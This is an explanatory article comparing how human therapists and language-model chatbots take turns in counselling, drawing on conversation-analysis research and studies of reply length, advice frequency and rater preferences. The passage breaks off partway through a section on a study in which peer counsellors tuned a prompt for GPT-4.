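# How language models and human therapists differ in turn-taking, and why it matters for mental-health chatbots

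## How counsellors and chatbots take turns

Counselling and psychotherapy work almost entirely through conversation. A client describes a difficulty, a trained helper responds, and over weeks or months they try to understand it and change something. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many people have taken the same difficulties to chatbots, programs that use large language models to reply to whatever the user types. A few of these chatbots are designed for mental-health care, but most are general-purpose. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Sword Health, attributes their appeal to low cost, privacy and immediate availability.

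A counsellor and a chatbot may draw on the same textbook knowledge of grief or panic and still handle a conversation very differently. Much of the difference lies in turn-taking, which covers who speaks when, for how long, and what kind of reply each turn prompts. A turn is everything one speaker says or writes before the other responds.

### Handing over the floor

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) gives the standard account of turn-taking, a short set of rules drawn from tape recordings of ordinary talk. Speakers build turns out of units, each a word, a phrase, a clause or a sentence, and listeners can usually tell in advance where a unit will end. The speaker may change at the end of each unit. If the current speaker has picked out the next person, say by asking them a question, that person has to talk.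 Otherwise anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn. If nobody does, the current speaker may continue, and the same rules apply at the end of the next unit.

Under these rules, unlike in a formal debate, nobody sets the length of a turn beforehand. A speaker has a right to one unit and gets a second only if the other person doesn't start speaking when the first ends. Turns in ordinary talk therefore tend to be short, and a listener helps to produce a long story by passing up chances to speak.

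*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the usual gap between speakers at about 200 milliseconds. The review *Human turn-taking development* reports a later figure, an average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages. Yet people need 600 to 800 milliseconds to name a drawing of a common object, as Meyer (2023) points out in *Timing in Conversation*, so listeners must often be preparing their answers while the other person is still talking. Because gaps are usually so short, a long one can carry meaning. After a request, for instance, it may suggest reluctance.

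A listener can also say "uh-huh" to show that they noticed an opening to speak and are declining it. Earlier writers had treated such sounds as signals of attention. In *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982), Schegloff objected that a listener who makes these sounds only claims to be paying attention, and that one who keeps looking at the speaker has already shown it. He argued that a listener who says "uh-huh" assumes the speaker is partway through a longer stretch of talk and passes up the chance to take a full turn, including the chance to ask what the speaker meant. He called these sounds continuers.

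Continuers such as "mm hm" are less neutral than they seem. In one of Schegloff's recordings, a woman phones a radio show and dramatically acts out how she waved at a taxi that drove past her. The host says "mm hm" instead of giving the reaction she was after. She then drops the story and describes herself waving her arm in her own living room, until he laughs.

### Silence after a client's story

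In everyday conversation, people normally let no more than about one second of silence pass. Therapists allow much longer silences, and researchers who study silence in therapy usually count only pauses of at least three seconds.

Knol, Koole and colleagues (2020), in *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk*, studied three sessions of one Belgian woman's treatment for depression with psychodynamic therapy, which comes from the psychoanalytic tradition. They collected 74 moments at which she reached a possible stopping point, the therapist said "mh mh", and at least three seconds of silence followed. In 45, the patient then said more on the same subject, often with more feeling. In 27, the therapist moved on to something else, which the patient never did. In the other two, the therapist remarked on the silence itself, once after almost 72 seconds.

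In one sequence that shows the mechanism well, the patient has been talking about the pity she feels for her mother and for herself. After a silence of nearly 12 seconds, she says that this makes her sad. After another silence of almost 26 seconds, she says in an unsteady voice that it is painful. In between, the therapist says little beyond "mh mh" and a few of the patient's own words. A list of suggestions seems unlikely to have led her to say this, but the study cannot rule that out because it covers only one patient and one therapist, with no sessions in which the therapist spoke up instead.

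Silence can also mean that the client is stuck. Fenner (2024), in *Silence after narratives by patients in psychodynamic psychotherapy*, searched about 29 hours of video from a training clinic in Heidelberg for silences that followed a patient's story and a continuer from the therapist, such as "hm hm". She kept the 21 that the therapist ended without changing the subject, which lasted 5.5 seconds on average. In these silences, each person was waiting for the other to speak. One patient described how a florist's window puts her into a different state of mind, then looked at the therapist to show that she had finished. The therapist said "hm hm" and went on taking notes. About eight seconds later, the therapist asked where the patient was at such moments, and the patient answered.

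Fenner reads many of these silences as unspoken requests for help. The therapists responded with a question in 11 cases and with an interpretation, their own idea of what lay behind the story, in six. Twice they challenged the patient's view, and twice they reworded the patient's point. Her categories do not include advice. She left out every silence that a patient broke, so we cannot use her numbers to work out how often waiting works. The therapists were also trainees. The recordings do show how many cues a therapist has when deciding whether to wait, such as where the patient is looking, whether the voice has dropped and what the hands are doing.

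### What a counsellor's turn can do

Turns also differ in what they do, even when they are the same length. Suppose a client writes, "My sister has stopped answering my calls. I keep lying awake going over the last thing I said to her, and now I can't concentrate at work either." The table lists five kinds of turn a helper might reply with.

| Kind of turn | What it does | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
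| Minimal response | Shows listening in a few words and leaves the client free to go on | "That sounds hard." |
| Reflection | Gives back what the client said or felt without adding a new topic | "You keep going back to that last conversation, and it follows you into the day." |
| Inquiry | Asks for information or a fuller account | "What happened the last time you two spoke?" |
| Psychoeducation | Teaches something about a psychological problem or how a treatment works | "Worry keeps the body alert, and that makes it harder to fall asleep." |
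| Suggestion, or advice | Proposes something concrete to do | "You could send her a short message tonight." |

The inquiry in the table is an open question, one that "yes" or "no" will not answer. The client could also get a reply of this sort, which runs to 150 words without the numerals:

> I'm sorry you're going through this. Being cut off by a sibling is painful, and it makes sense that your sleep and work are suffering. You could:
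>
> 1. send her a short message that apologises without defending yourself, which gives her room to reply when she is ready
> 2. set aside fifteen minutes in the early evening to think it over, then move on to something else
> 3. protect your sleep by keeping your phone out of the bedroom and getting up for a while if you lie awake longer than twenty minutes
> 4. work on one task for twenty-five minutes, then take a five-minute break, which can help when concentration is poor
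> 5. talk to a friend you trust, who may see the situation differently
>
> If this lasts more than two weeks, I suggest speaking to a therapist. Would you like help drafting the message?

The reply with the list opens with sympathy, and each tip is ordinary self-help. But the first tip only makes sense if the client owes her sister an apology, and she hasn't yet told anyone what happened. Counsellors call this premature problem-solving, which means offering solutions before anyone has explored the client's situation. The five replies also make different responses easy. It is easiest for the client to go on with her story after "That sounds hard", and to pick a tip or say thank you after the list.

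The boundaries between these kinds of turn are less clear than they look in a table. Baldo and colleagues, whose scheme has ten "moves", sort turns by function and ignore grammar, so "What evidence supports that idea?" counts as a challenge to a belief even though it is a question. They count "mm-hm" as reflection when it shows that the therapist is following, and otherwise don't count it as a move. Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, treats minimal responses as a separate category that includes short sympathetic remarks. To count in English, a reply can have at most ten words, and the client has to follow it with at least five. Two studies may therefore classify the same short reply differently. By Qi's definition, minimal responses are nearly absent from counselling dialogues that language models wrote, and are more common in human speech than in human text chat.

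### Exploration before advice

Most counselling courses teach the kinds of turn in a rough order. The textbook *Helping Skills* by Hill (2020) divides the work into exploration, insight and action. In the exploration stage, the helper gets the client to talk through thoughts and feelings. The insight stage covers where the trouble comes from and what keeps it going. In the action stage, the client decides what to do about it. Listening, reflection and open questions belong mostly to the first stage, and suggestions to the last. Helpers don't have to follow the stages strictly in order. *A Multistage Fine-Tuning and Empathy Alignment Approach*, a 2026 paper on a support chatbot, uses an adaptation of Hill's model in which the helper chooses a stage based on what the person needs at that moment.

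Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, involves more teaching and homework than this description might suggest. But CBT therapists still try to let clients reach their own conclusions, by leading them through a series of questions, a method called guided discovery. A therapist might ask the client above what she thinks her sister's silence means, then what else it could mean, then how she could find out. She may well decide to write a short message, which is also the first tip on the list, but she would have reached that decision herself, and the therapist would have learned along the way whether an apology was in order.

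Motivational interviewing goes furthest in holding advice back. SAMHSA, the US health agency, quotes the method's founders, William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, in *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019). They describe it as a counselling style for ambivalence about change, such as both wanting and not wanting to stop drinking. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change and avoids unsolicited advice. Miller and Rollnick wanted counsellors to resist what they called the "righting reflex". Psychwire's *The Righting Reflex* explains it as the automatic, well-meant urge to spot a problem and solve it for the other person. According to *Motivational Interviewing*, an article on the method's phases, the opening phase includes little action planning. If an idea for a solution comes up early, the counsellor can tell the client they will come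 back to it later.

*Nonprofessional Peer Support to Improve Mental Health* reports a randomised trial of an online course in peer counselling, which recorded volunteers before and after they took the course. Beforehand, they spent 34% of a session on advice and other attempts to influence the talker, and about 3% on restating what they had heard or on open questions. They also made 163 utterances in half an hour, which fell to 34 after the course. Untrained humans, then, also give early advice, so a comparison between a chatbot and "humans" depends heavily on which humans the researchers chose.

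### What a text chatbot changes

A user who sends a message in a text chat gives up the floor completely. In the terms of Sacks and colleagues, the user selects the next speaker with every message, and that speaker is always the model. The model then produces one complete reply, usually within seconds. The user cannot come in after the first sentence, as a listener could in speech, so the reply continues until the model stops writing, without the pressure that keeps spoken turns short.

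Waiting is not possible either. Ordinary chat software runs the model when a message arrives and at no other time. Imagine Knol's patient typing to a chatbot. If she sends the sentence about pitying her mother, a full reply arrives long before her 12 seconds are up. If she holds the sentence back until she knows what comes next, the model has nothing to respond to, and the pause leaves no trace in the text. A chatbot can write "I see", of course. What follows is an empty box for the next message, without a person on the other side who is visibly waiting. (Voice assistants that a user can interrupt are a different case.)

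Like chatbots, human counsellors who work by text can't see the client's face or hear their voice, but they keep some control over timing. They can wait a minute before replying, or let a client send three messages in a row. Baldo and colleagues, who compared transcripts of spoken therapy with typed replies from models, concede that the medium may account for part of the difference they measured. It cannot account for all of it, because a chatbot can write "That sounds hard" and stop instead of writing 150 words.

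### Words per turn and the talk-to-listen ratio

Two measures describe how much each person says. Words per turn is the number of words a speaker uses divided by the number of turns they take. The talk-to-listen ratio is the helper's words divided by the client's words, so a ratio above one means the helper says more than the client.

Suppose the client with the silent sister sends her 28-word message, and a counsellor answers, "That sounds hard" (3 words). The client goes on, "I told her she only rings when she wants money. I don't even know why I said it. She'd had a bad week" (23). The counsellor says, "And you wish you could take it back" (8). The client replies, "Yes. And I'm scared she believes I meant it" (9), and the counsellor asks, "What would you want her to know?" (7). The counsellor has used 18 words in three turns, an average of 6 per turn. The client has used 60, so the talk-to-listen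 ratio is 18 ÷ 60 = 0.3.

A chatbot might answer the same opening message with the 150-word list. The client then writes "Thanks. I'll think about writing to her" (7 words), and the chatbot replies with a draft and comments totalling 130 words. Over two turns the chatbot writes 280 words, an average of 140 per turn, and the client writes 35, a ratio of 8 to 1.

Both figures depend on how the researcher counts. If the first conversation had been spoken, the counsellor might have said "mm-hm" three times during the client's second turn. Meyer notes that researchers often do not count such sounds as turns. If they do, the counsellor has 21 words in six turns, and words per turn drops from 6 to 3.5, while the ratio only rises from 0.3 to 0.35. In text chat, people split one thought over several messages, so Qi merged consecutive messages from the same speaker before counting. A client who types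 very little will also push the ratio up, whatever the helper does.

### Coding what each turn does

To find out when a helper asks, reflects or advises, somebody has to label the turns. Three established instruments recur in research on chatbots:

- The Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions (MULTI) describes in 60 plainly worded items what a therapist did in a session, across eight schools of therapy, without grading it.
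- The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) rates how closely a session keeps to motivational interviewing, partly by counting questions and reflections.
- The Cognitive Therapy Scale, also known as the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, scores a therapist's competence in CBT, guided discovery included.

A high mark on the second or third means the helper did that particular therapy well. It is of little use for judging a helper who was attempting something else, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't attempting any particular therapy.

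Baldo and colleagues derived their ten moves from MULTI items, then had five licensed psychologists label 868 therapist turns from real and demonstration sessions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.71 for inquiry and 0.65 for reflection, but 0.59 for suggestions, 0.58 for psychoeducation and 0.34 for challenges. Coders can therefore identify questions and reflections fairly well, but are less reliable at identifying challenges. Many newer studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies another model's replies. The judge Baldo and colleagues used agreed with the psychologists about as closely as the psychologists agreed with each other (0.64 against 0.63 on average), so it is usable as a coder but has the same weaknesses.

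## Replies to the same written message

The simplest way to compare therapists with language models is to give both the same client message and look at their replies. This way, neither gets a more talkative client or an easier problem. Researchers have run this test repeatedly since 2024, mostly with messages they wrote themselves or took from public forums.

### Seventeen therapists and seven chatbots

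*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) is the study of this kind most relevant to turn-taking, because each helper had to write a series of replies. The researchers invented two clients and wrote five or six messages for each. The first wants to stay with a girlfriend against the family's wishes, in a vaguely described culture. The second describes depression and social anxiety, and later mentions suicide. Seventeen licensed therapists, with between 3 and 49 years in practice, saw one message at a time in an online form and typed an answer as if they were texting a real person. They took about 20 minutes to complete both scenarios.

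On 1 May 2024 the researchers sent seven chatbots the same messages. Three were general-purpose assistants (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet), which their makers have since replaced. Replika and Pi are companion apps for personal conversation, and Character.ai and Chai let people talk to characters that other users have created.

Every therapist and chatbot received the same scripted messages, whatever they replied. If a therapist asked how long the couple had been together, the next message in the script still followed. Two raters then labelled every reply with codes from the MULTI, and one reply could get several codes. The table gives average totals over both scenarios. The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if therapists and chatbots did not really differ.

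| Measure | Therapists | Chatbots | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 | .002 |
| Requests for elaboration | 6.6 | 3.4 | .001 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 | .003 |
| Psychoeducation | 2.4 | 3.7 | .02 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 | .02 |
| Affirmation (pointing out something positive) | 0.8 | 2.3 | .045 |
| Sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 | .16 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.7 | 2.0 | .37 |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 | .78 |

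The two scripts contain about 11 messages. Dividing the paper's published average totals by 11 gives about 36 words per reply for a therapist and 129 for a chatbot, though the paper does not report these per-reply figures itself. If each code applied at most once per reply, therapists asked for more detail in about six in ten replies and suggested something in about one in four. Chatbots asked for more detail in about three in ten and suggested something in about two in three. Therapists made 2.2 requests for detail per suggestion, compared with about 0.45 for chatbots.

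The chatbots may have made some of their extra suggestions just because they wrote more. Per thousand words, therapists made more coded suggestions than chatbots (7.6 against 5.2), although a list of five tips probably counted as one suggestion. Length cannot explain why the chatbots asked fewer questions, since they wrote 3.6 times as much as the therapists but asked for elaboration about half as often.

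The first three rows are also the most secure statistically, as only they would remain significant after a strict correction for running nine tests. The test statistic for word count implies that the chatbot wrote more in 109 of the 119 possible pairings of the 17 therapists with the 7 chatbots. There is no good evidence that therapists disclosed more about themselves (P = .37), although the abstract lists self-disclosure among the things they did more. Word counts also varied far more among chatbots than among therapists (a standard deviation of 878 words against 163), so the chatbot figure of 129 words does not describe any particular product.

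### What the therapists objected to

After writing their own replies, the therapists read conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika and thought aloud about them, without knowing which chatbot was which. They liked a good deal of what they read, especially how the chatbots validated the client's feelings and reflected them back. One said that ChatGPT's opening in the first scenario was close to what a therapist would write. They mostly objected to what came after the opening, when the chatbots moved quickly to suggestions or psychoeducation.

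Several therapists wanted questions at that point. One noted that nobody knew whether the client had met the girlfriend last night or three years ago, and thought suggestions would work only once someone had found out. Another said clients are more likely to believe conclusions they reach themselves, which is also the reasoning behind guided discovery.

Therapists also criticized the tone of Replika's advice. One compared the advice to that of an intern who tells clients what to do out of a wish to help, which is a fair description of the righting reflex. Another thought the suggestions were great but would have phrased them as questions, such as whether the client had considered telling the family what makes the girlfriend such a good match. A question keeps the same content but lets the client say no or explain why the suggestion would never work.

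The therapists also disliked how generic the advice was. One found ChatGPT's tips about relaxing and eating properly dismissive. Another pointed out that in some traditional families the father's word is final, so advice to reason with the parents would show a client from such a family that the chatbot had not understood. The therapist thought the client might then shut down. Scholich and colleagues could not test this prediction about the client's next turn, because their client was scripted and always sent the next message.

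In their comments, the therapists preferred Pi's shorter replies to ChatGPT's textbook manner, and one found Pi's easier to digest. Their rankings were less consistent. Pi came first in the family scenario, though the margin could be due to chance, and ChatGPT clearly won the second, so the therapists evidently cared about more than brevity.

### Sentences, word classes and readability

Most other studies of this kind use a single message and a single reply, and many analyze the language closely. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, wrote 18 short scenes from couples therapy and collected answers from 13 experts, most of them psychologists, and from ChatGPT 4.0. The experts knew they were competing with ChatGPT, had a month to write with no word limit, and voted for the best human answer to each scene. The researchers picked the best of ChatGPT's answers,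 which it generated from a long prompt defining empathy, therapeutic alliance and other qualities of good therapy. In March 2024, 830 members of the US public rated the selected answers.

ChatGPT's answers were 1.91 times as long as the experts'. The gap was smaller than the factor of 3.6 in the scripted conversations, perhaps because experts write more when they have a month and only one chance to answer. ChatGPT's answers contained 2.56 times as many nouns and 2.78 times as many adjectives. After adjusting for length, Hatch and colleagues still found 31% more nouns and 40% more adjectives, but no reliable difference in verbs, adverbs or pronouns. They suggest that ChatGPT may put the couple's situation in context better, since nouns name things and adjectives describe them. However, general phrases such as "healthy communication" and "emotional needs" would raise the counts in much the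 same way, so the counts don't establish that ChatGPT gave more context.

*Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and De Choudhury, 2025) is the largest comparison, but its human replies come from Reddit members rather than therapists. It used 24,114 posts from 55 mental-health communities and compared members' comments with replies from GPT-4-Turbo and, as a check, from Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4-Turbo's replies were clearly longer than the members' comments (a standardised difference of 0.63), mostly because they contained more sentences, since the sentences themselves were only slightly longer (0.17). It also used longer words. Its replies required about 11 years of schooling to understand, compared with about 7 for the members' comments. The paper calls this "higher readability", but a higher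 score on its scale means a harder text.

Another study took patients' questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists reply, and compared the therapists' answers with answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all first released in 2024. The study is similarly confusing about readability. Its abstract describes the models' answers as more readable, but in the detailed results the therapists' answers scored higher than those of all three models on a scale where higher means easier to read. The detailed results are more reliable, and they agree with the Reddit data. All three models also wrote longer answers than the therapists. The published effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen GPT-4o answer is longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time, and a Gemini answer about 83% of the time.

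The models in the Counsel Chat comparison used more hedges, such as "possibly" and "it depends". These appear to be counts per answer, so longer answers would contain more hedges even if the style were the same. First-person words are better evidence of a difference in style, because therapists used more of them in shorter answers. Compared with Reddit members, GPT-4-Turbo used "I" and related words 70% less and "you" 39% more. Much of this difference arises because members go to Reddit to tell their own stories. Counsellors usually avoid doing that, so the 70% figure does not measure the difference between models and therapists.

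Saha and colleagues also read a sample of 50 posts with their replies. The model typically acknowledged the difficulty, then listed suggestions in bullet points, often the same ones from post to post (see a professional, join a support group). Members asked clarifying and follow-up questions, and tended to expand on a single suggestion from their own experience. They were ordinary Reddit users with no training in asking such questions, so a lack of clinical training cannot fully explain why the model asked so few.

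### Why readers often prefer the longer reply

The models usually do well when people rate their replies, despite the therapists' complaints. In the couples study, ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the experts 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35. In the Counsel Chat comparison, 150 users rated the models' answers above the therapists' for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal, and 23 licensed therapists mostly did the same.

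Length seems to be part of the reason. In *An Active Inference Strategy for Prompting Reliable Responses from Large Language Models*, Shusterman, Waters and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that provides CBT for insomnia, built on Llama 2 (2023). One copy of the model drafted each answer from treatment manuals and a second copy checked it. Experienced insomnia therapists rated answers to 100 typical patient questions from 1 (potentially harmful) to 5 (expert), without knowing who had written them. The chatbot averaged 4.33 and a human therapist 4.07, a small but statistically significant lead. The chatbot's answers were also longer, at 420 characters against 244. When the researchers controlled for length, the lead disappeared (p = 0.895), and length itself predicted the ratings.

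This does not prove that the two sides were equally good. Most of the long answers came from the chatbot, so statistical adjustment has limited ability to separate the effect of length from that of authorship. A longer answer may also deserve its higher mark if it covers more of the manual. Still, the original scores of 4.33 and 4.07 are not evidence that the chatbot was the better therapist when answers were equally long.

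The raters were not assessing whether a reply asked the patient for more detail, as one of the example questions shows. A patient writes that there is often something to worry about and asks how to stop. The first copy of the model answers with advice about sleep habits. The second copy rejects this for missing the question and instead suggests challenging negative thoughts, setting aside a time to worry, and trying mindfulness. This is a better answer to the question as written, but neither copy asks what the patient is worried about.

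Evidence from outside mental health suggests that raters reward length in human writing too. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, the median answer was 47 words for eye specialists and between 97.5 and 239.5 words for four chatbots. Longer answers tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of about 0.36), and most of that relationship came from the specialists' answers.

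The rating forms probably add to this. The Counsel Chat raters judged whether a response was clear, answered the question, and was encouraging and respectful. A reply that covers five possibilities has five chances to answer the question, while "What happened the last time you two spoke?" answers nothing. None of those items gives credit for leaving the client room to continue. Reading is also cheap for a rater, who doesn't have to work out which of the five tips applies, or type a response to any of them. (LLM judges raise the same worry about length.)

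In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) had four psychologists and Llama 3.1, the 2024 model mentioned earlier, answer five invented patient messages. The messages were set in an internet-based CBT course for people with persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. To deal with length in advance, they gave the psychologists and the model the same target of 800 to 1,200 characters. Both exceeded it, with medians of 1,587 characters for the psychologists and 1,674 for the model. The 54 clinicians who rated the answers in late 2025 saw almost no difference in overall quality (3.96 for the psychologists and 4.00 for the model, out of 5) or in helpfulness (3.93 and 3.85). The model had a clear lead only on empathy, 4.31 to 4.08.

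When the replies were nearly equal in length, the model lost most of its usual advantage, but clinicians still criticized its replies. Thirty of the clinicians left comments. They described the model's replies as polished but generic, with sometimes excessive empathy and too little challenge, and the psychologists' replies as less tidy, more personal and more concrete. Scholich and colleagues had heard similar criticisms of chatbots that wrote far more than therapists did, so generic replies are apparently not just a side effect of length. However, raters may be quicker to comment when something annoys them.

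The psychologists' figure of 1,587 characters is about 260 words, at roughly six characters per word, or some seven times the length of a typical therapist reply in the scripted conversations. Human therapists write at length when treatment takes place through written messages, and readers in this study praised their concrete suggestions about what to change. But the patients were already partway through a structured course, and the therapists knew what the next step was supposed to be.

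Raters' scores also depend on who they think wrote the answer. In the couples study, people could barely tell the sources apart, correctly identifying 56% of the therapists' answers and 51% of ChatGPT's. Yet they gave an average score of 29.5 to answers they attributed to a therapist and 23.8 to those they attributed to ChatGPT. Therapists' answers that they mistook for ChatGPT's scored lowest, at 22.7. The therapists in the think-aloud sessions described above knew they were reading chatbots, which may explain some of their irritation, but the counts of words, questions and suggestions do not depend on that knowledge.

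### What a single reply leaves out

A therapist who answers a stranger on Counsel Chat may never hear from that person again, so they have good reason to include a suggestion straight away. In a first session, the same therapist might ask questions for half an hour. Single-reply studies therefore push human helpers towards the way chatbots usually reply, and probably understate the differences in reply length and in the timing of advice. They also cannot show whether a model that advises in its first reply would explore the problem in its second.

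Minimal responses cannot occur here, since Qi's definition requires the client to continue afterwards. Nobody would answer a couple's whole story with just "I see" in a contest for the best response, either. Even in the scripted conversations, therapists averaged 36 words, far more than a minimal response such as "mh mh".

The way researchers choose the human answer makes it even less typical. Hatch and colleagues used answers that won a vote among experts. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?* describes a test that used the top-voted therapist answer to each of 100 Counsel Chat questions. If voters like thorough answers, they will favour longer ones. Comparing models with top-voted answers is a harder test for the models, but it shows less about how therapists ordinarily write.

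The scripted design of Scholich and colleagues avoids some of this because it runs to about 11 replies, but its client can't react. A therapist's question brings in no new information and an unsuitable tip does no harm, so the design records the habits of therapists and chatbots without showing whether those habits would help or harm a client. The talk-to-listen ratio is also uninformative, because the researchers wrote all of the client's words beforehand.

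People who rate a model's reply highly may still not want help from a model. In the Counsel Chat comparison, 76% of users preferred to take mental-health questions to a human therapist, and only 4% of the therapists said they were at least somewhat likely to recommend a model for the type of advice a therapy session provides.

### Frequent advice is not firm advice

The studies so far suggest that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 gave a lot of advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) examines how firmly models give advice. Van Nuenen collected 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and compared the top-voted comment on each with replies from four low-cost models: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, Ministral 8B and a DeepSeek V3 model. He queried the models in January 2026, giving them only the text of each post and no instructions.

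His main measure, the "leave ratio", is the number of words such as "leave", "divorce" and "break up" as a share of those words plus words such as "stay", "communicate" and "compromise". A reply that talks only about leaving scores 1. Across all posts, the top comments averaged 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. On 153 posts, many of them about controlling partners or infidelity, at least 70% of the commenters used the language of leaving. On these posts, the top comments averaged 0.87 and the models 0.57, 0.56, 0.37 and 0.34.

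In one post, a woman writes that her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top comment calls this controlling behaviour, tells her that she does not need his permission to live her life, and advises her to make an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano replies that her frustration is understandable, then suggests an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. It makes more suggestions than the comment does, but does not tell her whether to stay or go. The models also used "might" and "could" more often than "should" and "must", and used words like "definitely" less than the commenters did.

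Van Nuenen argues that the models identify harm but don't go as far as endorsing action, and that a well-calibrated system would have moved closer to the commenters on the clearest cases. The gap widened instead, partly because of the method. He selected the 153 posts because the commenters there talked about leaving, which guarantees a high human score. The models did respond to these clearer cases, but less strongly. Their ratios rose by 0.14 to 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the commenters. The word lists are also crude, since a reply that recommends a safe exit and a talk with a counsellor about how to "communicate" loses points for the second part.

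The comparison group matters even more, because top-voted comments on this forum are blunter than most human advice. Voters reward certainty, and van Nuenen stresses that he does not treat these comments as the right answer. A counsellor would rarely tell a stranger to divorce based on one post, but would probably not suggest an open conversation with a controlling husband either, at least not before asking whether it was safe.

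The therapists in the 2024 study found chatbots too directive, while van Nuenen finds models not directive enough, but they applied different standards and had different problems in mind. The therapists disliked step-by-step instructions in an ambiguous family quarrel, where they wanted questions, but found the chatbots not directive enough once the second client mentioned suicide. A model can give plenty of instructions about communicating, reflecting and looking after oneself, and still avoid taking a position when the situation calls for one.

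The models' default behavior explains some of this better than inability does. In a further test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to respond as a commenter on the forum would. The gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in recommendations to leave by 38%. DeepSeek started telling people to leave their partners, but GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. All four models were cheap, and it is not known whether the strongest models of early 2026 would have answered the same way.

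## Models given the client's side of real counselling sessions

To see how models cope with real clients without putting anyone at risk, researchers take transcripts of counselling sessions and have a model write the counsellor's part. The model and the human counsellor then respond to the same client at the same point in the session. Clients in real sessions give partial answers, wander off the subject or just say "yeah". Scholich and colleagues, by contrast, invented their clients, and people who post on Reddit or Counsel Chat write one long message because they expect one answer.

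Researchers give models the client's side of real counselling sessions in two ways. In a next-turn test, the model reads both sides of the real session up to and including a client turn, then writes the counsellor's next turn. The researchers save that turn for comparison, but continue the session with the counsellor's real reply and repeat the test at the next client turn. In a replayed session, the model receives only the client's messages, in order, and writes every counsellor turn, building on its own earlier replies.

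In both designs, the client's next words were a reply to the human counsellor, not the model. Suppose the counsellor asked the client with the silent sister what happened the last time they spoke, and the client described the remark over money. If a model suggests sending a short message instead, a replayed session still continues with the remark over money, as though the client had ignored the suggestion. In a next-turn test, the model's turn has no consequences. The model also takes over a session that a human has been steering, so a model that would have spent the first ten minutes giving advice can't, because the transcript already contains ten minutes of the counsellor's questions. These tests can show how a model responds to a given client turn, but not how the client would have reacted to that response.

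### Longer turns and higher marks

Models write longer turns than the human therapist even when the transcript they are given is full of short ones. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models with an addiction psychiatrist on 34 transcripts of real motivational interviewing sessions. The psychiatrist's median turn was 7 words long, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 27, Gemma 3's 45 and Grok 3's 45.8. Yet on the MITI, the scoring code for motivational interviewing, Gemini ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts and the psychiatrist on 7. Gemini wrote the shortest turns of the three models, so length alone doesn't explain the ranking.

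Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, compared replies from three models with what therapists had said in real sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT. Eleven psychotherapists rated GPT-5.2's replies above the real therapists' for understanding, collaboration and fit with the therapy. Kamber and colleagues say this result applies only to the verbal content of isolated responses. This matters because a rater who sees only a therapist's "Okay, and then?" can't tell whether it succeeded in getting the client to talk.

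### Advice in answer to distress

Models did poorly in an early study of this kind, *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024). Chiu, Sharma and colleagues used 259 motivational interviewing conversations from public video sites, which other researchers had already classed as good (155) or poor (104). They told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to act as a professional therapist. The models wrote single replies within the transcripts and also held whole conversations with simulated clients. A classifier then checked each reply for 13 techniques.

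GPT-4 offered problem-solving 32 percentage points more often than the average human therapist, while therapists in the poor sessions exceeded that average by less than 5 points. When a client had just shared a negative emotion, GPT-4 offered problem-solving 18 points more often than the average therapist. It also asked about the client's experiences 14 points less often and proposed its first plan 2.6 turns earlier. Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often resembled low-quality therapists. The resemblance is only partial, because the models also reflected the client's feelings, needs and strengths more than the average therapist did, and therapists in the poor sessions did not. The classifier scored only 58% on a measure where 100% is perfect, so the individual figures are rough.

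### Peer counsellors and GPT-4 with the same manual

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024; final version October 2026) replayed whole sessions. The human counsellors were laypeople with 25 to 40 hours of training in CBT techniques, who see clients for single sessions on the text-chat platform Cheeseburger Therapy. Because these sessions were typed, the study avoids the difference between speech and text that complicates most other comparisons with real sessions.

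From May 2023 to October 2024, the researchers observed seven of these counsellors as they tried to get language models to follow their training manual. The counsellors played the client in 110 sessions, using real problems from their own lives, and met 60 times to discuss what the models had done. Then they edited the prompt. When a model failed to ask about the client's values, for example, they added an instruction to ask about them once the client had shared a troubling thought. They tried several GPT, Llama and Claude models and agreed on a prompt for GPT-4.

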